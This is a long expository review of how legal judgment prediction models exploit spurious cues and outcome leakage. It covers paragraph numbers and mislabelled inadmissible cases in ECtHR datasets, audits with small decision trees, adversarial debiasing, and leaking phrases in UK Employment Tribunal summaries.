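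*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls a test set misspecified if it differs from the training data but does not change the spurious correlations in a way that harms the model. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), says that for a test to be informative, the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label must reverse or become much weaker in the new data.

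Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many images of the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Testing the model on images from a second hospital would not reveal this shortcut if most of that hospital's patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes. The test images would have to include enough patients with collapsed lungs who had not yet been treated.

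Researchers can check whether a test set is likely to miss shortcuts by testing many models on both the original data and the new data. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that this pattern disappears when a test set meets their conditions for revealing reliance on spurious features. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern, so those datasets are probably poor tests for shortcuts, though some researchers had taken the pattern as evidence that spurious correlations rarely cause harm in practice.

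The absence of the pattern is weaker evidence because it can have other causes. For example, if the new data are so different that every model does badly, there will be no upward trend, but we can infer little about shortcuts from this.

Anyone who tests a legal model on later judgments or on a different court also needs to check whether the suspected feature still correlates with the outcome there. LexGLUE's later ECtHR cases come from the same court as its training cases, so drafting habits may well have carried over. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. In law, a registry's switch to a new template could be one, provided the court's caseload and the applicable rules stayed much the same.

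### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

Even if the correlation reverses for some of the new cases, the average accuracy may not show it. Suppose 90% of new cases come from registries that use the phrase as before, and 10% come from one where the phrase agrees with the outcome only a fifth of the time. The combined rule scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, compared with 80% for the legal signal alone. The combined rule looks like the better model but gets four out of five cases from that registry wrong.

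*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what defines them. The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a large subset of the new examples on which the models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They checked the result on models not used in the search.

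The datasets contained images and online comments rather than legal cases. For chest X-rays, the correlation across models between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new hospital's images was 0.86 for all 71,433 images, but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. In a dataset of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, the method found a subset of about half the 52,823 new examples where the correlation was −0.3 or lower. In PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, a subset with a correlation that low made up only 6% of the new examples.

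An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might be expected to find one, so the subsets it finds need to be compared with others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the method was not simply collecting difficult examples. The result also held when the researchers searched with one family of models and checked with another.

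MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. A negative correlation across models is a weaker finding, because it describes a tendency and doesn't mean the top model comes last. The method also doesn't identify the feature responsible. In the X-ray data, the selected subset contained more patients with certain pleural conditions, but that does not establish what the models relied on.

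Applying OODSelect to court cases would require training hundreds of classifiers, and it would be less informative about prompted models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models that combine images and language, without training them on the task, and found mostly strong positive correlations. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the examples may all have been new to those models or all have been in the training data.

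### Changing only the cue

Ordinary cases can still help identify suspicious features. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for testing text classifiers, looks at cases in which a feature is present but the correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. It checks whether the model predicts the usual label more often in these cases than when the feature is absent. In the worked example, 25 of the 500 cases without a violation contain the phrase. The combined rule predicts a violation in all 25 and in none of the other 475. The legal signal alone wrongly predicts a violation in 20% of each group.

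A difference between the groups does not prove that the model relies on the phrase. Cases with the phrase may have other things in common, such as a type of complaint that the registry usually describes in those words, and the model may be responding to the complaint. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison only as a first screen, then tests the remaining features by editing the texts.

To establish that the model relies on the phrase, a researcher has to change the phrase and keep the rest of the case the same. In the worked example, removing the phrase from a judgment changes its contribution to the log-odds from +2.94 to −2.94. The combined rule then switches from "violation" to "no violation" whatever the legal signal, while a model that uses only the legal signal gives the same answer. New law, unfamiliar vocabulary and the difficulty of the case can't explain the switch, because they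 are the same in both versions. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct outcome, since the test only compares the model's two answers.

If deleting a phrase leaves a broken sentence, the model's output may change because of the broken sentence rather than the missing phrase. A researcher should therefore also make a similar edit elsewhere in the text and compare the effects. *Knowledge is Power* applies this approach to legal texts in its masking experiments, which cover paragraph numbers among other features.

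## Paragraph numbers and stock phrases in human-rights cases

In 2022 T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested whether a classifier based on Legal-BERT relied on paragraph numbers in ECtHR cases. They had trained it to predict whether the court found a violation of any Convention article. Its macro-F1 on held-out cases was 81.23, but fell to 51.16 when they deleted only the paragraph numbers from those cases.

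The cases came from a dataset older than LexGLUE. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) released it with about 11,500 cases from the court's public database. In that paper, a coin toss scored 49.1 on the test set, so the classifier did little better than chance without the paragraph numbers.

### Inadmissible applications labelled "non-violation"

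The numbers were predictive because the 2019 dataset labels inadmissible applications "non-violation", even though the court doesn't examine whether the state violated the Convention in those cases. The court declares an application inadmissible if, for example, the applicant missed the deadline or did not first use the remedies available in the national courts. T.Y.S.S and colleagues counted 2,608 inadmissible applications among the 7,100 training cases. They make up 73% of the 3,549 cases labelled "non-violation".

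An independent recount produced almost the same figure. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, found 2,612 inadmissible cases in the training set and 24 that were partly inadmissible. Only 652 of the 3,549 were cases in which the court had examined the complaint and found no violation. They also found cases in which the court's conclusion implied a violation but didn't contain the keywords that the dataset's creators had searched for.

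Inadmissible cases look different because the court lays out their documents differently. A judgment on an admissible case starts with a section on the procedure, which introduces the applicant and the lawyers. The facts come next, and their paragraph numbers continue from the procedure section. A decision on an inadmissible case usually starts the facts with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. The dataset contains only the facts section, so it keeps this sentence for inadmissible cases but leaves out the equivalent information for admissible ones.

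| Training set | Violation | "Non-violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Cases containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

From these figures, a rule that predicted "non-violation" whenever the text contained the word "represented" would get about 75% of the training cases right. (The main text of the 2022 paper links the word to the "positive class", which would normally mean violations, but the paper's own counts show the reverse.)

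The data is split by date, with training cases up to 2013 and test cases from 2014 to 2018. This split did not reveal the problem because 631 of the 1,024 "non-violation" test cases are also inadmissible, and a model could still recognize them by their layout.

In an example case from the 2019 paper, one of the models gave high weight to the first paragraph of the facts, though Chalkidis and colleagues noted that the paragraph seemed irrelevant. This may be an early sign of the problem. They also checked for demographic bias by replacing names, places and other named entities with general tags, which lowered the macro-F1 of their best model only from 82.0 to 80.1. That check could not have revealed a reliance on "represented", which isn't a named entity.

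### Interpreting the fall in macro-F1

T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained a new model on cases without paragraph numbers to check whether deleting the numbers had lowered the first model's score by removing information that any model would need. The new model scored 82.67, slightly higher than the first model. The text without numbers therefore contained enough information to predict the labels, but the first model had not learned to use it.

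The size of the fall is harder to interpret. Some inadmissible cases in the training data are so short that they have no paragraph numbers, so the first model may have learned that a text without numbers is a "non-violation". Deleting the numbers would then have given it a misleading cue rather than just removing one. The paper doesn't break the errors down by outcome, which would help to settle this, or report a control edit, such as deleting other digits. On either explanation, the predictions depended on the court's numbering, which a lawyer's own summary of a case would not have.

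The new model's high score also doesn't prove that it assessed the merits of the complaints. The data still included the inadmissible cases and their stock sentence. From the published counts for the test set, we can work out how well a model could do by recognising only inadmissible cases. If it predicted "non-violation" for all 631 of them and "violation" for the other 2,367 cases, it would get every violation and every inadmissible case right. It would be wrong about all 393 remaining "non-violation" cases, and in nearly all of those the court examined the complaint and rejected it.

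| | Macro-precision | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of inadmissible cases (calculated) | 91.7 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Best model in the 2019 paper | 90.4 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Coin toss | 50.4 | 50.5 | 49.1 |

Macro-precision here is the share of predictions of each class that are correct, averaged over the two classes. The detector's scores are very close to those of the best 2019 model, a version of BERT that reads the case paragraph by paragraph. This doesn't prove that the BERT model worked the same way, since different errors could produce similar averages. Checking would require scoring it separately on the admissible cases. But a macro-F1 of 82 on this test set is no evidence that a model can tell a justified complaint from an unjustified one. In a 2025 review of research on the court, Zambrano still cites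 the figure, describing it as an accuracy of 82%, and credits the improvement to deep learning and a larger dataset.

Recognising inadmissible cases can be useful, because those applicants lose too, but the model has to rely on something that exists before the decision, such as a missed deadline. The layout can't be used to predict the outcome, because the document only has that layout once the court has decided to reject the application.

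### Finding suspicious words with small decision trees

T.Y.S.S and colleagues also wanted to find cues that nobody had suspected in advance. Their audit used decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains a given word. It had four steps:

1. Score how strongly each word is associated with an outcome, and discard words with weak associations.
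2. Train a tree that asks at most three questions in a row.
3. Record the words that the tree uses, remove them from the vocabulary and train another tree. Repeat this several times.
4. Give the recorded words to a legal expert, who sorts them into spurious and genuine ones.

The most predictive words tend to be near the top of a decision tree. Removing them after each round brings the next most predictive words to the top, which works better for this purpose than growing a single large tree. The expert then only has to read a list of words, which takes far less time than marking up whole cases.

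The score in the first step is called local mutual information. For a word t and an outcome y, it is

LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log [p(t | y) / p(t)]

The logarithm measures how much more common the word is among cases with that outcome than among all cases. Used alone, it favours rare words, whose link to an outcome may be due to chance. Multiplying by p(t, y), which is how often the word and the outcome occur together, corrects for this.

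The table's figures for "represented" show the effect. Here we count cases instead of occurrences of the word, and use natural logarithms. The word appears in 68% of "non-violation" cases and about 42% of all cases, so the logarithm is 0.47. Cases that contain the word and have that outcome make up 34% of all cases, so the word's LMI is 0.34 × 0.47 = 0.16. A word that appeared in only seven cases, all of them "non-violation", would have a higher logarithm (0.69) but an LMI of about 0.0007.

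The first trees performed almost as well as the BERT models, which suggests that a few individual words carried much of the signal. After the fifth round, the trees' performance on this dataset dropped steeply.

The expert marked eight words as spurious: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most fit the stock sentence about the applicant and the lawyer. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of cases that had ended in a violation, their trained models switched to predicting no violation. The paper doesn't give the number of cases they tried or the share that switched, so the result shows that the word can change a prediction, but not how often.

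### Cues in a dataset without inadmissible cases

The researchers also audited the ECtHR cases in LexGLUE, nearly all of which are admissible. They used three tasks: predicting which articles the applicant alleged the state had violated, predicting which articles the court found violated, and predicting the violations when the model is also given the allegations.

Some shortcuts remain even when inadmissible cases are left out. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, is at issue in 60% of the training cases. When an applicant invokes it, the court finds a violation 85% of the time, compared with only 31% for Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. A model can therefore do well by recognising that a case is about a trial, without assessing whether the trial was fair.

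Telling the model which articles the applicant invoked makes it less dependent on recognising the topic. T.Y.S.S and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, which counts a case as a negative example for an article only if the applicant invoked that article and the court found no violation of it. On the task with known allegations, their baseline model's macro-F1 was 68.23 under ordinary scoring and 58.95 under the stricter scoring. The gap suggests that part of the ordinary score came from ruling out articles that were never at issue.

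The court's database does not always list every allegation. Xu and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand in 2023 and found allegations missing from the database in about a quarter of them. In such cases, a model that receives the "known" allegations gets an incomplete list.

Sorting the words was also harder for LexGLUE. For predicting violated articles, the expert's list of spurious words includes "arrested", "detained" and "investigation". Her test, a demanding one, was whether a word could enter into legal reasoning by itself. She rejected "religious" because the legally relevant word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". But "detained" is evidence that someone lost their liberty, which a claim under Article 5 depends on, even though it doesn't settle whether the detention was lawful. A model that learned to ignore the word could lose legally relevant information. There is little such doubt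 about "represented" or the paragraph numbers.

Another limit of the audit is that it works best when a few words provide most of the predictive information. When the trees predicted allegations, removing words barely reduced their performance, even after several rounds, because the trees could use many other words about police misconduct or court proceedings.

### Training a model to ignore the cues

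Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but there is no simple way to hide a text's length or every trace of the respondent state from a model. T.Y.S.S and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, in which one part of a model is trained to recover the unwanted information and the rest is trained to make this difficult.

The model's feature extractor, F, converts the text x into a list of numbers that represents the case. A classifier, C, predicts the outcome y from those numbers. The researchers added three discriminators, which try to predict something else from the same numbers: the respondent state, the approximate number of sentences, and which of the spurious words the text contains. Each discriminator Dₖ learns to minimise its own loss, L(Dₖ(F(x)), zₖ), where zₖ is the correct answer about cue k. Meanwhile, the extractor and the classifier learn to minimise

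L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), zₖ)

The first term rewards correct predictions of the outcome. The minus sign before the second term rewards the extractor when the discriminators fail. The constant λₖ sets the weight given to hiding cue k.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and each discriminator allows all the parts to be trained together. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the technique to make a network's features similar across sources of data. The layer passes the extractor's features to the discriminator unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back during training by −λ, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

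For example, suppose that increasing one of the extractor's parameters would reduce the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.8 and the state discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. In ordinary joint training, both would push the parameter up. With λ = 1, the layer reverses the second push, so the net push is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 upwards, and the model keeps the information because it helps enough with predicting the outcome. If increasing the parameter reduced the classifier's loss at a rate of only 0.2, the net push would be 0.3 downwards, and the model would start to discard the information. Adversarial training thus penalizes the use of a cue but doesn't prevent it.

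*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that adversarial training reduces the information about personal characteristics in text but may not remove it completely. The discriminator's score during training was not a reliable guide to how much remained, so the paper recommends training a separate model afterwards to see whether it can still recover the attribute. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical for its task and points to later methods that remove such information better.

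T.Y.S.S and colleagues do not report a check with a separate model. They found that their model gave high weight to the first words of sentences before they added the discriminators, and they took this as a sign that it was counting sentences. With all three discriminators, this pattern weakened but did not disappear.

### Agreement with experts

The researchers judged the remedy mainly by whether the model relied more on the paragraphs that an expert considered relevant. They scored the words with integrated gradients, an attribution method, and combined the scores by paragraph. Attribution methods are not always a reliable guide to how a model works. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, for example, the researchers took the model's ten highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the percentage that the expert had also marked.

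The p-value in the table compares the last two models. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the discriminators had no real effect. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Task | Random choice | Baseline | Paragraph numbers removed | Discriminators added as well | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (validation set) | 38.67 (4.52) | 39.04 (4.31) | 41.81 (3.59) | 44.42 (3.40) | 0.164 |
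| Any violation (test set) | 28.22 (3.16) | 29.73 (3.28) | 31.53 (3.43) | 34.48 (3.74) | 0.013 |
| Articles alleged | 36.65 (2.91) | 39.07 (2.94) | 41.47 (3.06) | 44.84 (3.13) | 0.031 |
| Articles violated | 36.65 (2.91) | 40.10 (3.02) | 41.93 (2.88) | 45.95 (3.09) | 0.008 |
| Articles violated, allegations known | 36.65 (2.91) | 41.36 (3.02) | 41.86 (2.86) | 44.91 (3.18) | 0.071 |

Agreement with the expert rose at each stage and on every task, but only modestly. When predicting violated articles, the final model found 4.6 of every ten paragraphs the expert marked, compared with 4.0 for the baseline and 3.7 for random choice. The baseline's lead over random choice is about one standard error. The final model still missed more than half of the expert's paragraphs on every task.

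The statistical support is also uneven, with three of the five p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for five comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.01, and then only the result for violated articles is significant. The paper doesn't test the final model against the original baseline or random choice.

The samples are small. For the first dataset, the appendix describes 25 cases from each of the validation and test sets, although the main text in one place implies 50 from each. The three LexGLUE tasks share 50 cases that one expert had annotated for *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021). The expert marked the paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations, not those that explained the court's decision. T.Y.S.S and colleagues assumed that the same paragraphs would matter for the violation.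 This is plausible for a paragraph about a beating by police, but less so for one about the state's efforts to investigate it, because those efforts may be why the court found no violation. The result with the lowest p-value therefore depends on markings made for a different task.

For the first dataset, the same expert, a co-author of the paper, sorted the words and marked the paragraphs. She already knew many of the cases. She also compared the two models' highlighted words in 40 LexGLUE cases, which she saw in random order, and rated them from −2 to 2. Her average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.55 for whether the highlighted words were enough to support the prediction, and from 0.475 to 0.625 for how well the model avoided irrelevant words. Both final ratings are close to the middle of the scale. Her approval is weaker evidence than an independent expert's would be, because the training discouraged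 the model from using words that she considered irrelevant.

Accuracy on held-out cases changed little. With all the discriminators, macro-F1 was 81.53 for any violation (81.23 for the baseline), 58.06 for violated articles (58.80) and 69.26 when the model was given the allegations (68.23). The remedy is meant to help on cases where the cues are absent or misleading, but the paper doesn't test the discriminators on such cases. Inserting "represented" into the test cases again, for instance, would have shown whether the final model's predictions still switched. The paper's only evidence that the remedy makes predictions more accurate when the cues change is the test with paragraph numbers.

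### Later work on the court

*Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey of legal AI, describes the method's improvements in agreement with experts as marginal. T.Y.S.S and colleagues had suggested that agreement between several experts would be a natural upper limit for a model, and that nobody had measured it. All four later helped measure it in the study by Xu and colleagues, which found only weak agreement between two experts. Differences among lawyers therefore partly explain why agreement with a single expert was below 50%. They don't explain all of it, because the study found that models agreed with experts even less than the two experts agreed with each other.

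*VECHR* (Xu, Staufer and colleagues, 2023) introduced another dataset from the same group, with a test on different kinds of cases. Models had to identify why the court had treated an applicant as vulnerable, for example because of detention or migration. They were trained only on cases about Article 3, which prohibits torture, and then tested on more Article 3 cases and on 282 cases about other articles. Macro-F1 for a model that reads the whole text fell from 31.46 on the Article 3 test cases to 26.43 on the others. Adding a description of each type of vulnerability to the input raised the score on those 282 cases to 33.11.

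Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to models that rely on the facts typical of a type of case and have not learned the concept of vulnerability. The evidence also fits other explanations. Micro-F1 rose from 45.32 to 58.46 on the new cases, perhaps because more of them involved no vulnerability (51%, versus 31% of the test cases). Xu and colleagues also warn that the court repeats phrases in cases against the same state or about the same violation, and that a model may treat these phrases as legally relevant. They froze Legal-BERT's parameters during training, partly to make the model less sensitive to superficial cues, but did not measure whether this helped.

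Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset without the inadmissible cases. They started with about 390,000 documents from the court's database and ended up with 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without one. A Legal-BERT classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a balanced selection of these cases. This is well above chance, so the facts sections contain a signal that doesn't depend on admissibility. That signal may still come partly from how court staff write up the facts once they know the decision.

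They then used two methods to extract the passages on which the classifier seemed to base its predictions of a violation, and showed a legal expert the passages from ten cases. In nine of the cases for one method and seven for the other, the expert found that the passages neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to infer one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based".

Namazov and colleagues print 25 fragments from one case, *Malayevy v. Russia*. Fourteen contain what appear to be paragraph numbers, as in "eviction . 13 . on 29", because the numbers rise in order from 4 to 19. The new dataset evidently kept the numbering. The classifier may not have relied on the numbers, since the extraction method may favour the boundaries between paragraphs, and the numbers should be less predictive now that the inadmissible cases are gone. Namazov and colleagues did not repeat the 2022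 test of deleting the numbers and running the classifier again, which would show whether the numbers still affect its predictions.

All these results concern fine-tuned classifiers, but more recent research on the court has turned to prompted models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) gives language models the facts and alleged violations from 30 recent cases on freedom of expression, and has human annotators and other models assess the quality of their reasoning. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the mislabelled data, so it has had less chance to learn that low paragraph numbers mean "non-violation". It could still have learned the court's drafting habits from judgments in its training data, and the same deletion test would work on it.

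## Judgment texts that reveal the outcome

The wording and layout of a judgment can both reveal its outcome. Outcome leakage means that a model's input contains information that exists only because the court has already decided the case. Most datasets for outcome prediction are vulnerable to this because they take their input from the judgment, whose writer selected and worded the facts knowing how the case ended. Someone with a pending case has no judgment yet. A worker suing an employer, for instance, has a claim form and perhaps the employer's written response.

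Leaked information can be legally relevant, so it isn't always a spurious feature. If a tribunal finds that a manager knew about an employee's disability, that finding may decide a discrimination claim, and a lawyer asked to highlight the relevant passages would probably include it. But before the hearing, the two sides disputed what the manager knew, so there was no finding to give the model.

### Identification, classification and forecasting

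Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that the literature often calls prediction:

- Outcome identification is finding a result that the text states. It is useful for compiling statistics, such as how many eviction cases end with the tenant having to leave.
- Outcome classification (their term is "outcome-based judgement categorisation") is inferring the result of a decided case from other parts of the judgment, such as the facts section.
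- Outcome forecasting is predicting the result from documents that existed before the decision.

Forecasting uses text written before the court's decision, while classification uses text written afterwards. Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones doesn't turn classification into forecasting. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, point out that the 2019 ECtHR study by Chalkidis and colleagues split its cases by date but took the text from the judgments. Its models were therefore classifying later cases, not forecasting them.

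A question phrased in the future tense is a forecast only if the facts supplied with it come from documents written before the ruling. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) prompts models to predict how an Indian court is likely to rule on an appeal, given facts from the case proceedings. *NyayaRAG* (2025) describes a dataset designed to simulate realistic decision-making in India, but builds it from 56,387 Supreme Court case documents, which a legal search engine had tagged by component, such as facts, issues and arguments.

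Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers and found that only 12 (7%) actually predicted court decisions, though the share may have changed since. Many of the others were doing identification rather than prediction, because their input included the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues add that the models that did predict decisions were much less accurate.

### A stated result and an implied one

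Leakage is easy to spot when the text states the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators the example "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out". Striking out a claim means removing it without a full hearing, so the claimant has lost.

A judgment can reveal the outcome of a claim without stating it, as in this invented sentence from a disability discrimination case: "The claimant failed to show that her manager knew about her disability." A reader can tell that the parties disagreed about the manager's knowledge, that someone weighed the evidence, and that the claimant lost on that point. If her claim depended on the manager's knowledge, it failed. In her claim form, she would have said that she told her manager in March, and the employer would have denied it in its response, but neither document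 would have contained a finding that she failed to show it.

A researcher could find this sentence by searching for "claimant failed to". But the tribunal could instead have written, "Her manager did not know about her disability." That has no suspicious phrase and reads like an ordinary fact, although it is the tribunal's answer to the disputed question. To remove the leak, someone would have to rewrite the sentence to state that the claimant says she told her manager and the manager denies it, because deleting phrases can't restore the dispute.

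### The UK Employment Tribunal study

Watson and colleagues measured how much such wording helps models predict decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. One decision often settles several claims, so they predicted the outcome of each claim separately. Their dataset contains 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments.

For each claim, the models saw only a summary of the case facts, typically about 80 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a brief description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age". Language models had produced both from the judgment. Researchers had designed the summary prompt to exclude statements of the outcome, but at least one of two annotators still marked leakage in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%).

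Each claim had one of three labels: win (39.5% of all claims), loss (48.8%) or other (11.7%), which covers results such as an order to submit more evidence. Under the labelling guidelines, claims that were withdrawn or settled by agreement count as losses, so "loss" doesn't always mean that the tribunal rejected the claim. DeepSeek, an openly available language model, labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the test claims. The researchers kept all claims from the same judgment on the same side of the training/test split.

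The researchers compared three kinds of model. The simplest were linear classifiers that give each word or short phrase a weight for each outcome. The second was a classifier that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from an existing language model. The third was DeepSeek, prompted with either no examples or five. A linear classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent trigrams (three-word sequences) scored best, with a macro-F1 of 62.27. DeepSeek scored about 47 without examples and 54 with them. Its scores are weak evidence about prompted models in general, because the researchers chose it partly for its low cost.

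Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 when given the same summaries and descriptions. Watson and colleagues warn against concluding that the classifiers reason better than lawyers. The classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled claims how often each kind of claim ends in a win, a loss or another result, and the students had no such training.

All but one of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on the claims with marked leakage than on the rest. The exception, which used only single words, scored 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think it missed the leaks because a leak usually takes several words to express, as in "was unfairly dismissed".

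This gap is suggestive, but the two groups of claims may differ in other ways. For example, claims that the tribunal struck out might be easier to recognise from their facts. Annotators were also instructed to choose "none" when neither text explicitly stated the outcome, so claims labelled "none" may still contain implied results, like the one about the manager's knowledge.

### Finding the revealing phrases

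To find out which phrases the best classifier relied on, the researchers asked DeepSeek to sort the classifier's 5,000 trigrams into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage. They did not give DeepSeek the classifier's weights or the outcomes. DeepSeek flagged 200 trigrams (4%) as explicit or implicit leakage.

Explicit cues state the result, for instance that a claim "succeeds" or "fails". Implicit cues suggest it through the wording of a finding, for instance that evidence was "not accepted" or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. The flagged trigrams also included procedural phrases, such as "sought to amend". The flagged trigrams were more likely than the others to have very large weights. "Claimant failed to" counted strongly towards a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" counted strongly towards a win.

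Some of these may not be leakage. "Unauthorised deduction from" is probably the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim that a claimant could name on the claim form. If wage claims succeed more often than others, a forecasting model may properly use that fact. "Claimant failed to" could introduce a finding, such as "claimant failed to prove her case", or an event from before the case began, such as "claimant failed to attend a disciplinary meeting".

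The expert check also gave little support to DeepSeek's classifications. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged 30 of the trigrams, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories, without seeing its answers. They agreed with each other on whether the phrase revealed the outcome for 73% of the trigrams. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, when random guessing would produce about 50%. Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list that covers many of the strong cues, not one that is right about every phrase. That is reasonable for showing that a group of phrases matters, but errors in the list make the group hard to interpret.

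### Scores with and without the phrases

The researchers then ran three experiments with the flagged phrases.

| Version of the trigram model | Phrases available in training | Phrases available in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | All | 62.27 |
| Flagged phrases only | The 200 flagged | The 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| Masked at test time | All | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| Retrained without them | All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

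A model given only the 200 flagged phrases scored within about six points of the original model and beat the law students. Always answering "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. Part of the phrase-only model's score of 56.07 may come from phrases that name the type of claim, so the score doesn't measure leakage alone.

Removing the same phrases made surprisingly little difference. The original model lost 1.42 points when the phrases were removed from the test texts, and a model trained without them scored only 0.65 points below the original. This is probably because other phrases carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues interpret the retrained model's score as evidence that useful legal signals remain without the shortcuts.

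Some of those other phrases could also be leaks that DeepSeek missed. Trigrams overlap, so "the claimant failed to show" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to show". If DeepSeek flagged only "claimant failed to", the retrained model could still use the other two. It could also use findings that the summary presents as plain facts. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need these 200 phrases, but it may still need leakage. Scoring the retrained model on only the 839 test claims without marked leakage would be a better check, and rewriting the summaries to contain only what each side alleged would be a stronger one.

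Watson and colleagues give these scores without confidence intervals. With 1,128 test claims, an accuracy of 62% would have a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, or a 95% margin of roughly 2.8 points either way. The margin for macro-F1 is probably wider, because macro-F1 gives the small "other" class a third of the weight and because claims from the same judgment are not independent.

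Comparing two versions of the model on the same claims is more precise than this, but how much more depends on how many predictions changed. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, a fall of 1.42 points is a net loss of about 16 correct answers. If masking turned 38 right answers wrong and 22 wrong answers right, chance would rarely produce a split that uneven. If the numbers were instead 108 and 92, the net loss would be the same but could easily be due to chance. The fall of 0.65 points after retraining is a net loss of only about seven correct answers. The evidence that masking these phrases has at most a small effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has any effect.

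The masked texts were still summaries of judgments and kept many of the tribunal's findings, which a claim form would not contain. A small effect from masking therefore doesn't show that the model would do nearly as well on a pending claim.

Watson and colleagues conclude that scores on judgment texts can overstate what a model can predict, but that researchers can still use these texts if they check them for leakage. They do not claim to have built a model that forecasts tribunal decisions. They think the most direct remedy is to train on documents from before the decision, but researchers have little access to the tribunal's claim and response forms. They also warn that a prompted language model may have been trained on the published decisions or later commentary on them. Removing phrases from the input would not prevent that kind of leakage.

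### The same cases before and after judgment

In an earlier study, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues predicted the outcomes of the same ECtHR cases from text written before the decision and from text written after it. The earlier text was the communicated case, the document that JURI SAYS also uses. It summarises the applicant's account of the facts and lists questions for the government. The later text was the facts section published with the final decision.

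The researchers trained three models on each kind of text and tested them on one year's decisions at a time, using only earlier decisions for training. The models were a linear classifier based on sequences of one to five words, Legal-BERT, and H-BERT, a version of BERT that encodes each fact separately before combining them. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Text and model | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
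|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicated case, linear classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Communicated case, H-BERT | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Communicated case, Legal-BERT | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Final facts, linear classifier | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Final facts, H-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Final facts, Legal-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

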